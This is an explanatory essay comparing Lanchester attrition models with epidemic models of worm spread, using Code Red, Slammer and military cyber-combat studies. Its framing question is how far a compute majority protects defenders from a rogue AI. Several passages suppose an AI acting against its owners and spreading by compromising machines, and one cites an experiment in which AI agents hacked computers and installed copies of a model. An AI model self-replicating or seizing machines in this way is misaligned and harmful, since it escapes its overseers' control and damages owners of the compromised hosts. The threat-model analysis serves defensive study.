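# Attrition and epidemic models of cyber conflict, and the value of a compute majority against a rogue AI

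## How attrition models and epidemic models work

Researchers use attrition models and epidemic models, two families of differential equations, to describe fights between computers that an attacker controls and computers that a defender still holds. In attrition models, which come from military science, each side destroys the other's units. In epidemic models, which come from medicine, infected machines infect others. The two can give very different forecasts from the same starting numbers. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its owners' wishes and outside their control. Defenders have a compute majority against it if they and the AI systems loyal to them hold most of the available computing power. The difference between the forecasts matters when estimating how much safer the defenders would be with ten times the rogue AI's computing power than with an even split.

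A host is any computer or device on a network that someone can attack. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker gain control of a host, an exploit is a working method of using that flaw (usually a piece of software), and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. If an attacker runs an exploit against an unpatched host, the host becomes compromised, meaning that the attacker controls it. The US standards agency NIST uses "vulnerability" more broadly, to cover weak procedures as well as faulty software. Software updates can't fix a weak procedure, such as a help desk giving out passwords.

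### Aimed fire and the square law

The attrition family goes back to a British engineer's book on air power. Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, considered two forces with long-range guns, Blue and Red, in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Write B and R for the numbers still fighting. Let r be the number of Blue units that one Red unit destroys per unit of time, and b the number of Red units that one Blue unit destroys. Then:

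dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

When Red's gunners can pick out individual targets, Blue's losses depend on how many Red units are shooting and how well they shoot. The number of Blue units doesn't affect these losses, because each gunner always has a target.

To find the winner, divide the first equation by the second, which removes time and leaves dB/dR = rR/bB. Rearranged, that is bB dB = rR dR, and integrating both sides gives

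bB² − rR² = constant.

The left side of the equation keeps its starting value for the whole battle. If that value is positive, R can reach zero but B cannot, so Blue wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its individual effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is called the square law.

In Lanchester's example, 1,000 Blue units meet 500 equally good Red ones. The constant is 1,000² − 500² = 750,000 (with b and r set to 1), so when the last Red unit falls, Blue has √750,000 left, or about 866. Blue has lost about 134 units and destroyed 500. If the remaining 866 then meet a second Red force of 500, about 707 survive. Blue has now lost about 293 units and destroyed 1,000, although the two Red forces together would have equalled Blue's original strength.

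The square law squares the number of units because adding units has two benefits. Doubling Blue's force doubles the fire that Red takes, and it also halves the share of Red's fire that falls on each Blue unit. Better weapons bring only the first benefit. Lanchester supposed that one man with a machine gun delivers as much effective fire as sixteen riflemen, and asked how many gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. The square law gives 250, not the 63 or so that dividing by sixteen would suggest. With 250 gunners in place of 1,000 riflemen, each man takes four times as much enemy fire and lasts a quarter as long. He delivers sixteen times a rifleman's fire for a quarter of the time, so he is worth four riflemen.

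*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) describes a battle in which one side has twice as many units, but the other side's units are three times as effective. The larger side wins because the model squares its numerical advantage, and 2² is more than 3. But if the smaller force can split the larger one in half and fight the halves one at a time, it wins both fights and keeps nearly 60 percent of its units. *Lanchester's Equations and Cyberwarfare* (Markowsky and Markowsky, 2021) applies the same arithmetic to drones and to denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic.

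Under the square law, defenders who outnumber a rogue AI ten to one have 100 times its fighting strength if the units on both sides are equally effective. They would destroy its whole force while losing about half a percent of their own. To match them, the rogue AI would need units 100 times as effective as theirs.

The value of a tenfold lead in computing power depends on whether the lead is in the number of machines or in the effectiveness of each one. Ten times as many machines of the same kind give an advantage of a factor of 100. If the number of machines is the same, and each is ten times as effective but as easy to knock out as before, the factor is only 10, for the same reason that the machine-gunners lost. MacKay shows that counting soldiers one by one or in groups gives the same winner, provided a group of N takes N times as long to destroy. A large data center may not take proportionally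 longer to knock out. If one exploit can compromise the whole building as easily as a laptop, the building counts as one unit, however much computing power it contains.

### Unaimed fire and the linear law

Now suppose that neither side can see individual targets, and each fires into an area where it knows the enemy to be. A shell that lands at random in a field is twice as likely to hit someone if twice as many people are standing there. Losses then depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

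dB/dt = −rRB

dR/dt = −bBR

The constants r and b now also reflect the size of the area. Dividing one equation by the other gives dB/dR = r/b, and integrating gives bB − rR = constant. Fighting strength is now effectiveness times the number of units, rather than the number squared, which is the linear law. When 1,000 units fight 500 equally effective ones, 500 of the larger force survive, compared with 866 under the square law.

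Aimed and unaimed fire differ in the risk to each unit. Under aimed fire, a Blue unit's risk is rR/B, which falls as Blue grows because the enemy's fire spreads over more targets. Under unaimed fire, the risk is rR regardless of Blue's size, so a bigger force still shoots more but no longer protects its members. Lanchester found much the same for battles with swords and axes, where an unbroken line lets each man face about one opponent while the surplus men wait behind. Under the linear law, defenders with a ten-to-one lead are ten times as strong as the attackers and lose a tenth of their force in a complete victory.

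Moving from one law to the other can change who wins. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen, again with one gunner delivering the fire of sixteen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the gunners' strength is 1,600 to 1,200 and the riflemen lose. If the riflemen charge to within aiming distance and lose half their men on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000 (600²) against the gunners' 160,000 (16 × 100²), and they win. So a force with superior numbers needs to see what it is shooting at, and its opponent benefits from scattering and hiding. For computers, the corresponding question is whether defenders can find the attacker's machines.

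A large force can lose the advantage of its numbers even when nobody hides. MacKay considers a few highly effective units among a great many weak ones. The few find targets everywhere, but the many cannot use their full numbers, so each of the few faces a fixed amount of fire however large the opposing force is. In that case, a small force that would clearly win under the linear law wins at least the early part of the fight, even if it would lose under the square law.

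The two laws only approximate real battles. Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, calls them crude but roughly explanatory and points to Iwo Jima, while MacKay reports that attempts to fit them to battles have only partly succeeded. In air combat, the case Lanchester had in mind, Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, found no square law in the data but did find a lasting difference between attacking and defending.

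### Infection, recovery and the threshold for spread

Epidemic models start from *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927), which showed that an epidemic can stop long before it runs out of people to infect.

Their model, in its simplest form, sorts a fixed population into three states. For computers these are susceptible machines (S), which have the vulnerability; infected machines (I), which the attacker controls; and recovered machines, which the defenders have cleaned and patched. Textbooks write R for the recovered, but R already stands for Red, so let it be P for patched:

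dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dP/dt = γI

An infected machine must reach a susceptible one to infect it, so the rate of new infections depends on the product of S and I. The constant β measures how readily such contacts happen and succeed, and γ is the rate at which an infected machine recovers. If the average infection lasts two hours, γ is one half per hour.

The middle equation can be rewritten as I × (βS − γ), so the number of infected machines grows only while βS is larger than γ, that is, while S is above the threshold γ/β. Epidemiologists express the same condition with the effective reproduction number, βS/γ, which is the number of further infections that one infected machine causes before it recovers. Infections increase when this number is above 1, according to MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model*.

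An infection grows if the number of susceptible hosts is above the threshold, regardless of how many machines are already infected. Below the threshold, the number of compromised machines falls whether the attacker starts with a hundred or 100,000, though the larger start does more damage during the decline.

When the number of susceptible hosts is just above the threshold, outbreaks are small. The textbook section *The Threshold Theorem of epidemiology* puts the total number infected at about twice the excess over the threshold. If the threshold is 10,000 susceptible hosts and the network has 10,500, the outbreak infects about 1,000 and dies out with some 9,500 still vulnerable. Patching 500 hosts beforehand would have prevented the outbreak. The epidemic ends because susceptible hosts become too sparse to sustain it, long before they run out, which is the kind of explanation Kermack and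 McKendrick were looking for.

The "recovered" state assumes that a machine which leaves the infected group is immune for good. This is a strong assumption, because cleaning a computer removes the malware but may leave the vulnerability in place. *E-UDE* (Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) therefore moves cleaned but unpatched machines straight back to the susceptible group. If every infected machine were cleaned but not patched, a worm above the threshold would persist indefinitely, at a level where new infections balance the cleaning.

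### Growth without recovery

Take recovery away altogether and the three equations reduce to one. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived it for Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads itself from host to host) that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Let N be the number of vulnerable hosts, a the proportion that the worm already holds, and K the number of new hosts that one infected host can find and compromise per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable host is still free. Later on, a proportion a of the worm's hits land on machines it already has, so each infected host gains only K(1 − a) per hour. There are Na infected hosts, and in a short time dt they add

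N da = (Na) K(1 − a) dt,

which simplifies to da/dt = Ka(1 − a). The solution is the logistic curve:

a = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T)))

The fraction of vulnerable machines that are compromised grows exponentially at first, passes one half at time T, and levels off as the worm runs out of targets. K is the rate at which compromised machines multiply while targets are plentiful, and T sets only the timing of the outbreak.

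Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to the hourly count of probes arriving at one site and got K = 1.8 per hour, which means a doubling about every 23 minutes in the early phase. When the worm woke up again on August 1 the fit gave about 0.7. The code was the same, so they inferred that a little under 40 percent of the original vulnerable servers were left. Patching had slowed the worm because a program that tries addresses at random hits a vulnerable host less often when fewer exist. (For such a worm the growth rate is the number of addresses that each infected host tries per hour, times the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable hosts.)

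What does a larger start buy the attacker? Suppose the worm begins with v of V vulnerable hosts. Solving the logistic equation for the time at which it holds a share α gives

t = (1/K) × [ln(α/(1 − α)) + ln((V − v)/v)].

The time is inversely proportional to the growth rate but depends only logarithmically on the starting number. For a million vulnerable hosts, the worm takes the following times to hold 90 percent of them.

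| Hosts compromised at the start | Growth rate 1.8 per hour | Growth rate 3.6 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.8 hours | 1.9 hours |

At Code Red's speed, each tenfold increase in the starting number of hosts saves the attacker about 1.3 hours, shifting the growth curve earlier without changing its shape. Doubling the growth rate halves the time. To save as much time through numbers alone, an attacker would have to start with about 29,000 hosts instead of 100.

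The starting number can still matter, because real defenders can use a delay to patch machines. Staniford and colleagues assumed that nobody patches during the outbreak and that a compromised machine stays compromised, and under those assumptions a delay only postpones the same result. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) proposes slowing worms down to give administrators time to act. How much 1.3 hours would help depends on how fast they can patch.

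Recovery also affects how fast a worm spreads. *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014), a study of the worm Conficker, estimated that an infection lasted 156 minutes on average, which gives a recovery rate γ of about 0.38 per hour. A hypothetical worm with Code Red's growth rate and Conficker's recovery time would still grow at about 1.4 per hour, and each infected host would infect between four and five others before it recovered. Defenders would have to patch nearly four fifths of the vulnerable hosts in advance to keep it from spreading.

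Staniford and colleagues called their curve a reasonable first approximation. Kumar and colleagues, working with Code Red data a quarter of a century later, added network congestion, an active defensive response and a neural network to account for what the equations missed. Their typical error was about 66 percent lower than with a classical equation. The basic shape of the curve still holds, but hour-by-hour estimates require more than K and T.

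### Where the assumptions part

Set the linear law beside the epidemic equations and the loss terms turn out to have the same form, rRB in one and βSI in the other. A worm that tries addresses at random *is* firing into an area. What differs is where the lost machine goes. In Lanchester's equations it vanishes. In the epidemic equations the same βSI that leaves the susceptible group turns up in the infected group, so one side's loss is the other's gain. Call this conversion. If 10 attacking machines face 100 defended ones and the defenders lose one, attrition leaves 10 against 99, and conversion leaves 11 against 99, with the eleventh now looking for targets of its own. (There are in-between cases; Yildiz combines the two sets of equations so that malware weakens a fighting force without removing any of it.)

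Capturing a machine speeds up a worm's spread only if that machine does new work. The first version of Code Red had a bug that made every copy try the same sequences of addresses, so new copies mostly repeated what earlier ones had done. The worm spread linearly and never infected many machines. A corrected version, released within a week, spread exponentially.

The families also differ in whether fighting uses up the means of fighting. Economists call a good rival if one use leaves less of it for other uses, and non-rival otherwise. An artillery shell is rival because it can be fired only once, while a mathematical theorem is non-rival because any number of people can apply it at the same time. Lanchester's equations don't count ammunition, but the troops themselves are rival, since a soldier can aim at only one enemy at a time and stops firing when killed. In the epidemic equations, β stays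 the same however many hosts the worm has taken, so the exploit works as well on the last host as on the first, and every infected machine can use it at the same time. Whether real exploits behave this way is an empirical question, since each use gives defenders a chance to notice the flaw and patch it.

The two kinds of model also differ in the supply of new units. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) states that the square law assumes the forces can all reach each other, each unit can target enemies directly, and neither side gets reinforcements. MacKay notes that reinforcements are easy to add to the equations, but without them the weaker side cannot make up a deficit, which is why the starting numbers matter so much. An epidemic model consists entirely of reinforcement, which arrives in proportion to the current size of the force. The new units need not come from the defenders,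 since many internet hosts belong to neither side. If the rogue AI starts with a tenth as many machines as the defenders, the defenders' number stays fixed, and the AI's force multiplies at Code Red's early rate, the AI draws level in about 77 minutes.

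## The attrition view: malware weakens a fighting force

Code Red could multiply because each server it infected helped spread it. Researchers who study cyber attacks on armed forces usually assume that malware weakens a unit but doesn't turn it against its own side. A warship with malware in its fire-control system, for example, keeps fighting, but less effectively until its crew cleans the system. These researchers therefore keep Lanchester's equations for the fighting and let malware change one number in them, the rate at which an affected force destroys its enemy.

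There is a good case for modeling malware as a loss of fighting strength. Draeger and Öttl (2018) point out in *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* that discussions of malware within IT security tend to neglect its effects on the larger system that the computers serve. A commander needs to know whether the fleet can still win, and can't tell that from a count of infected computers. Lanchester's equations already include a number for how well each unit fights, so a modeler can represent malware damage by lowering that number. The equations also distinguish temporary from permanent losses, since a cleaned unit regains its full strength and a sunk one doesn't.

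### A sudden loss of firepower

The simplest version comes from Schramm's *Lanchester Models with Discontinuities* (2012), which Yildiz summarizes and extends. Blue and Red exchange aimed fire, so the square law applies. At some moment a cyber attack knocks out the network that Blue uses to coordinate its fire, and Blue's rate b drops at once to a lower value w (for "weakened"):

dR/dt = −bB before the attack

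dR/dt = −wB after the attack

dB/dt = −rR throughout

Yildiz gives each side 1,000 units and sets b at 0.5, w at 0.05 and r at 0.3. Red wins in his run with the attack. Without the attack, Blue would win with about 632 units left, because its strength is 500,000 (0.5 × 1,000²) against Red's 300,000.

Red has to attack early, because the attack doesn't restore the units Red has already lost. Once the attack has lowered Blue's rate, Blue wins only if 0.05 × B² is more than 0.3 × R², which means outnumbering Red by more than √6, or about 2.4 to 1. Without an attack, the battle would last about 2.7 time units, and Blue would reach that lead after about 1.8, with 667 units to Red's 272. An attack after that point can't save Red.

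Yildiz then adds a second jump, when Blue gets its network back and its rate returns to 0.5. In one run, Blue recovers in time and wins, but in the next, the outage lasts 30 percent longer and Red wins again.

The deadline for Blue's recovery follows from the square law. Let B₁ be Blue's numbers when the outage begins and B₂ its numbers when the outage ends. The outage reduces Blue's lead over Red by (b − w)(B₁² − B₂²), measured on the same scale as the strengths of 500,000 and 300,000. That lead is 200,000 at the start. If the attack comes at the very start, B₁ is 1,000, and Blue can still win as long as 0.45 × (1,000² − B₂²) stays below 200,000. Blue must therefore recover before it falls to about 745 units, which happens after about 0.87 time units.

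Yildiz concludes that halving an outage can cut the damage to a quarter, but his formula doesn't support this. The term B₁² − B₂² equals (B₁ − B₂)(B₁ + B₂), and B₁ + B₂ hardly changes during a short outage, so the damage is roughly proportional to the length of the outage. Halving the 0.87-unit outage would leave about 54 percent of the damage.

His advice to divide a force among several networks is sounder. If half of Blue's units use a separate network and the attack takes down only one of the two, Blue's average rate falls to 0.275 instead of 0.05. If the attack comes at the start, Red still wins, but with about 289 survivors instead of 913.

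Under the square law, numbers can also make up for a good deal of malware. A tenfold cut in its rate weakens Blue as much as the loss of 68 percent of its units would. To make good the damage without repairing the network, Blue would need reinforcements about 2.2 times the size of its surviving force. (Yildiz's own comparison gives three times. He squares the reinforcements separately instead of first adding them to the units already there.)

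### Malware and patches that spread through a force

A sudden jump is a fair description of an attack on one central server. Malware that passes from unit to unit weakens a force gradually, and the defenders can start cleaning up while it is still spreading. Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, put this process into the combat equations. Blue's force B now consists of susceptible units S, infected units I and patched units P, and only Red uses malware. Red's losses are

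dR/dt = −b(S + P) − wI

Susceptible and patched units fight at the full rate b, and infected units at the rate w. Blue's three groups change as follows:

dS/dt = −βSI − ηSP − rR(S/B)

dI/dt = βSI − ηIP − rR(I/B)

dP/dt = ηSP + ηIP − rR(P/B)

The last term in each line is the loss from Red's gunfire, and each group takes its share. The term βSI is infection, as in the standard epidemic model.

The terms with η are an addition to the standard model, in which an infected machine recovers at a fixed rate whatever happens to the others. Here a unit gets the patch from a patched unit that it meets and can then pass it on, so the patch spreads like a second worm. The constant η measures how readily this happens, and the patch works equally well on susceptible and infected units.

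To see how the two compete, leave out the gunfire for a moment, so that B stays constant. Every unit without the patch is either susceptible or infected, and the last equation becomes

dP/dt = ηP(B − P)

This is the logistic equation again, but now the patch is spreading, with a growth rate of ηB. The malware's spread rate β doesn't appear in the equation, so faster malware doesn't slow the patch down.

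The equation for infected units becomes dI/dt = I(βS − ηP). The infection therefore grows as long as

S/P > η/β

that is, as long as the ratio of susceptible to patched units is higher than the ratio of the patch rate to the spread rate. (With gunfire, the same condition determines whether the infected *share* of the force grows, because Red's fire thins out all three groups in proportion.)

In the standard epidemic model, infections grow only while the number of susceptible machines exceeds a fixed threshold. Here the threshold rises as the patch spreads, so if even one unit starts with the patch, the growth must eventually stop. To prevent any growth, Blue has to patch a share β/(β + η) of its force beforehand. That share is half if the malware and the patch spread at equal rates, and 91 percent if the malware spreads ten times as readily.

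The infection peaks when S/P has fallen to η/β. For equal rates this happens when S equals P, and the time has an exact formula. A susceptible unit is then equally likely to leave its group whether it meets an infected unit or a patched one, so dS/dt = −βS(B − S), which is a logistic curve running downward. With S₀, I₀ and P₀ for the starting numbers, the two curves are

S/(B − S) = [S₀/(B − S₀)] × e^(−βBt)

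P/(B − P) = [P₀/(B − P₀)] × e^(βBt)

Setting S equal to P and solving for t gives the time of the peak:

t = (1/(2βB)) × ln[S₀(S₀ + I₀) / (P₀(P₀ + I₀))]

In a force of 949 susceptible units, 1 infected unit and 50 patched ones, with both rates at 0.005, infections peak at about time 0.59 with only about 5 units infected. The malware and the patch spread equally well, but the patch starts from 50 units and the malware from one.

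If the patch rate is ten times lower, at 0.0005, the infection peaks near time 2.4 with about 837 units infected, roughly 160 times as many as before. By then almost no susceptible units remain, and Blue has to wait for the patch, which doesn't reach half of the force until about time 5.9. If Red is shooting throughout, Blue spends much of the battle at a fraction of its normal firepower.

### What decides the battle when both sides use malware

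Schramm and Gaver give malware only to Red. Yildiz writes the same equations for both sides, so that each can infect the other, and solves them numerically. In most of his runs, a healthy unit has a kill rate of 0.10 and an infected one 0.01, the spread rate is 0.005, and the patch rate is 0.0005. Each side starts with about 1,000 units, 50 of them patched.

If neither side has an infection, the battle is a draw. A single infected unit in Red's force is enough to give Blue a clear victory. As with worms, the size of the initial infection matters little. Starting Red with 50 or even 500 infected units does not change the winner and barely changes the length of the battle. Even from one unit, the malware reaches half the force in only about 1.5 time units, and the shooting takes several times as long.

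Patching matters far more. In another set of runs, each side has one infected unit, but Red has 13 percent more units in total and wins comfortably. Either cutting Red's patch rate by about 44 percent or reducing its initially patched units from 50 to 14 produces a draw. Yet when Yildiz makes the malware spread 160 times as readily within Red's force, Red still wins narrowly. He attributes this to diminishing returns from faster spread. The patch equation gives a more exact reason. Faster malware infects nearly all of Red sooner, but when Red recovers depends on the patch.

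The patch rate can also change which side wins. In one pair of runs, only Blue suffers from malware. Its healthy units are more than twice as effective as Red's (0.10 against 0.045), but its infected units have an effectiveness of only 0.01. Red wins when Blue's patch rate is 0.0002, but Blue wins at 0.0003.

Yildiz tracks which side is ahead in these battles by putting Blue's current average rate, b − (I/B)(b − w), into the square law. Blue is ahead whenever B/R is greater than the square root of the ratio of r to that average. Blue leads at first, but Red takes the lead as the malware spreads. The winner depends on how many Blue units are still alive when patching catches up with the malware. Yildiz found the reversal surprising, but a small change in almost any number can reverse a battle that is close to a draw. The two runs don't show how often patching would decide a real battle.

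He also sketches a defense in which Blue restricts its own network to slow the malware. He models the restriction as a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the spread of the malware, the spread of the patch and Blue's rate of fire. Under those equations the restriction never helps Blue. It slows all three while Red keeps firing at full speed, so halving Blue's network activity has the same effect as doubling Red's firepower. The restriction would make sense only if the patch could spread by another route, or if Blue could fire without the network.

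To avoid choosing cases by hand, Draeger and Öttl drew their parameters at random from wide ranges and ran 7,150 battles for each of several kinds of conflict, such as one in which only one side can patch. Their model is also more flexible, because a susceptible unit can get the patch without meeting a patched one, infected units are cleaned at a separate rate, and the malware attack, the patching and the shooting can start at different times.

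In a significant fraction of these battles, malware reversed the result that shooting alone would have produced. It tended to reduce the advantage of the stronger side. Draeger and Öttl also report that the most aggressive malware wasn't always the best choice for the attacker, and that patching as early as possible wasn't always best for the defender.

The finding about early patching is odd, because their model assigns no penalty to patching. It may result from how they wrote the equations. To fit historical battles better, they raise the number of attacking units to a power p, which ranges from 0 to 3. They do this separately for the susceptible, infected and patched units, then add the results. With p = 2, an uninfected force that has patched half its units has half the firepower of one that has patched none (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, against 1² = 1), although a patch should leave firepower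 unchanged. Early patching can therefore weaken a force in the model for no physical reason.

The reversals and the stronger side's weaker advantage agree with Yildiz's runs and are easier to believe than the fraction of battles that malware reverses. That fraction depends on the ranges, which Draeger and Öttl say they chose subjectively.

*Effects of a DDoS Attack on a Military Operation* (Kılıç, 2018) applies the same framework to floods of traffic from many machines, and Şengül (2019) recasts the framework as a network of conditional probabilities.

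### Fast networks and slow battles

Malware can cross a network in minutes, while a battle may last for days. Is it worth modeling the spread at all? Schramm and Gaver derived a rule for this. In the form that Yildiz gives, the malware is so fast that its spread needs no equations of its own if

S₀²β(b − w) ≫ 4bR₀²r

where ≫ means "is much larger than" and R₀ is Red's starting number. Faster and more damaging malware raises the left side, and faster shooting by Red raises the right.

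If the condition holds and patching is much slower than the malware, Blue's rate drops from b to w almost at once, and the model with a sudden jump gives the same answer with less work. If patching is much faster than the malware, the infection doesn't spread and the rate stays at b. If the left side of the condition is much smaller than the right, the battle ends before the malware has any effect. In each of these cases the coupling between network and battle is trivial, because the network only determines whether Blue's rate is b or w and perhaps when it switches.

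The rule works if both forces are measured as fractions of their original 1,000 units. With Yildiz's usual numbers, this turns a spread rate of 0.005 into 5. The left side of the rule is then about 0.41 and the right side about 0.04, so the malware counts as fast. This matches his runs, in which a single infected unit decides the battle. If the forces are instead measured in numbers of units, the two sides are about 400 and 40,000, and the rule wrongly implies that the malware is far too slow to matter.

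In those runs, the malware at first grows at a rate of about 4.7 per time unit and the patch at about 0.5, while healthy opponents of equal size destroy about a tenth of each other's force per time unit. Because the malware spreads almost instantly on the timescale of the battle and the patch doesn't, changes in the patch rate affected the results much more than changes in the spread rate. A model of this battle could therefore treat the malware's spread as instantaneous, but it would have to track the patch's spread over time.

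Schramm and Gaver's equations also need somebody to have the patch when the battle begins. If P starts at zero, it stays at zero, and the malware takes the whole force. Defenders start without a patch against a zero-day exploit, which uses a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so they first have to notice the attack. Schramm and Dimitrov (2012) add this detection step to an epidemic model in *Differential Equation Models for Sharp Threshold Dynamics*.

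In their model, the defenders monitor m of their N machines as sentinels, choosing a new random set each round, and can discover the malware only on an infected sentinel. Each infected sentinel has a chance α of raising no alarm during a round. In a round with I infected machines, the malware goes undetected with probability α^(Im/N). It spreads freely until it is discovered, after which every machine has a fixed chance per round of installing a patch.

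Suppose that 10 machines out of 1,000 are sentinels and that an infected sentinel has a 50% chance of raising the alarm. The chance of discovery passes one half once the number of infected machines, summed over all rounds, reaches 100. If the infection starts with one machine and doubles every round, this happens in the round with 64 infected machines. With 50 sentinels, it happens in the round with 16. Having five times as many sentinels gains the defenders only two rounds, but they face a quarter as many infected machines when they start patching.

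### Taking away the guns

In these models, only shooting destroys units. With b, w and r set to zero, Schramm and Gaver's equations describe only an outbreak inside Blue's force, which ends with every unit patched and no losses on either side. A fight wholly between computers may involve no shooting for malware to weaken, in which case the models cannot produce a winner.

An attacker might instead put machines out of action by wiping their disks, or the defenders might do so by cutting the power to a data center. Yildiz outlines a weapon made of two pieces of malware that are harmless alone but permanently disable a machine when both are on it. He also outlines an attack in which malware spreads among civilian computers, which then flood Blue's network with traffic. In this attack, the attacker's force does multiply as in an epidemic, but Blue loses the use of its machines only for a time.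 He left the numerical analysis of both to others. If the destruction also ran at network speed, there would no longer be a gap between fast malware and slow guns, which is what justifies leaving out the details of the spread.

The framework is sound for armies, but its numbers are illustrative. Yildiz recommends checking the models against real data, and Draeger and Öttl had no real conflict to compare theirs with. According to CNA (2024), a research organization whose analysts advise the US Navy, the world has never experienced full-scale cyberwarfare, so nobody has been able to measure the rates in such a war.

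Measuring w would be difficult in any case, because the same number of infected computers could do very different amounts of damage, depending on what they were doing. In *A Simultaneous Cyber-attack and a Missile Attack*, Nguyen considers a defense with six interceptors and two opportunities to fire at three incoming warheads. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, his formulas give an unaffected defense about a 75 percent chance of destroying all three. A defense that loses its first opportunity to malware can fire all six interceptors at the second and do just as well, though it then has none in reserve. If the malware instead disrupts coordination, so that several interceptors may target the same warhead, the chance drops to about 27 percent. That estimate is harsh because Nguyen treats sending all six at one warhead as no less likely than an even split. If each interceptor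 picked its target at random, the chance would be about 46 percent.

Taken at face value, the attrition view implies that a side with a large majority can win even when malware severely weakens it. Suppose the defenders have ten units for every one of the rogue AI's, and a healthy unit on either side has a rate of 0.1. Even if every defending unit is infected throughout and fights at 0.01, the defenders have ten times the AI's strength. They win and lose about 5 percent of their force, compared with 0.5 percent without malware. To overcome a ten-to-one majority, the AI would have to cut the defenders' rate more than a hundredfold.

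If all the defenders' machines had the same vulnerability, an attack that disables machines completely could reduce w to zero across the whole force, and a majority of any size would be helpless until somebody restored the machines. The models also assume that an infected unit still fights for its own side, even if it fights badly. A warship's crew can usually ensure this, but a compromised server has no crew, and the attacker can use it against its former owners.

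## The epidemic view: compromised machines multiply

An attacker who can use captured servers doesn't need a large force at the start, because it can build one from the defenders' machines. On the epidemic view, this is the most important fact about cyber conflict. The attacker's growth rate determines how soon most of the vulnerable machines fall, and its starting strength hardly matters. The best evidence comes from two worms of the early 2000s, which infected most of the vulnerable hosts before anyone could organize a defense. More evidence came in May 2026 from an experiment in which AI agents hacked computers and installed working copies of a model on them.

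### From shared disks to the open internet

The first epidemic models of malware were fairly reassuring. In 1991 Kephart and White, at IBM, adapted the equations for infectious disease to computer viruses, which then spread mostly on shared disks. In their model, each computer could infect only its neighbors in a network, and a cleaned computer could be reinfected immediately. Their main result was that limited defenses work as long as the infection rate stays below a critical threshold, according to the summary in *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003).

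Data from the period were consistent with this. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) analyzed virus incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Only a small fraction of the known viruses had caused any incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. Infections grew more slowly than exponentially, which makes sense if people exchange software mainly within small circles. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) also found that even successful viruses spread far more slowly than some people had claimed.

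Worms changed both conditions. Most worms can reach any target on the internet directly, according to Zou, Gong and Towsley's *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (2002), so a model in which machines infect only their neighbors no longer fits. Worms also don't need a person to carry a disk. According to *Internet Quarantine*, they typically spread many orders of magnitude faster than older viruses, while people clean machines at roughly the same speed as before. Defenses that had kept viruses below the threshold were therefore far too slow for worms.

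### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red's second version, the one with the working random-number generator, appeared at about 10:00 UTC on July 19, 2001. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, tracked it by recording the probes that reached nonexistent hosts in a large block of internet addresses. They counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours, with as many as 2,000 new ones a minute. A logistic curve with a growth rate of 1.6 per hour fits their data reasonably well. It implies a doubling time of 26 minutes early on, and it puts the halfway point about six hours into the outbreak. (The rate of 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues estimated gives 23 minutes.)

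Microsoft had released a patch 23 days before the outbreak. From July 24, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 randomly chosen infected machines every day to see how many had been patched. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percent a day, although the worm was widely reported and experts had predicted its return on August 1. When it returned, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent. Restarting a machine removed the worm but left the flaw, and on July 19 the worm was so active that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

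Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on January 25, 2003, was more than 100 times as fast. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer account by the same researchers, reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 hosts and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At a constant growth rate, a worm that started on one machine would have needed less than three minutes to reach that many. Slammer slowed down because its copies competed for network bandwidth.

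| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts infected | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Early doubling time | 23 to 37 minutes, depending on the estimate | 8.5 seconds |
| Time to saturation | Still growing slowly after 14 hours, when its code halted the spread | More than 90 percent within 10 minutes |

The 37-minute estimate for Code Red comes from *Inside the Slammer Worm*. A patch for Slammer also existed before the outbreak. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but even the earliest blocks came long after it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

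### How patching and congestion slow a worm

Zou and colleagues argued that the logistic curve leaves out two things that happened on July 19. People patched, cleaned and disconnected machines while the worm was spreading, and the flood of probes overloaded some routers, which slowed the worm down. In their two-factor model, S is the number of susceptible hosts, I the number currently infected, J the number that the worm has ever infected, and N the total:

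dS/dt = −βSI − μSJ

dI/dt = βSI − γI

β = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

The term μSJ is the rate at which people protect susceptible machines because they have learned of the worm, so it grows with the number of victims. As in the standard epidemic model, γ is the rate at which people clean infected machines. The third line represents congestion. Zou and colleagues set η to 3, so the infection rate drops to an eighth of its original value if the worm holds half of all hosts at once.

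According to the logistic model, Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable server online by 19:00 UTC, nine hours into the outbreak. The two-factor model puts the share at about 60 percent. It also reproduces a fall in the number of attacking machines during the last hours of the day, which the logistic model can't do with any parameters because its curve never goes down. Zou and colleagues chose their parameters to fit the data, so a close fit alone would prove little, but the fall is good evidence that something was removing infected machines.

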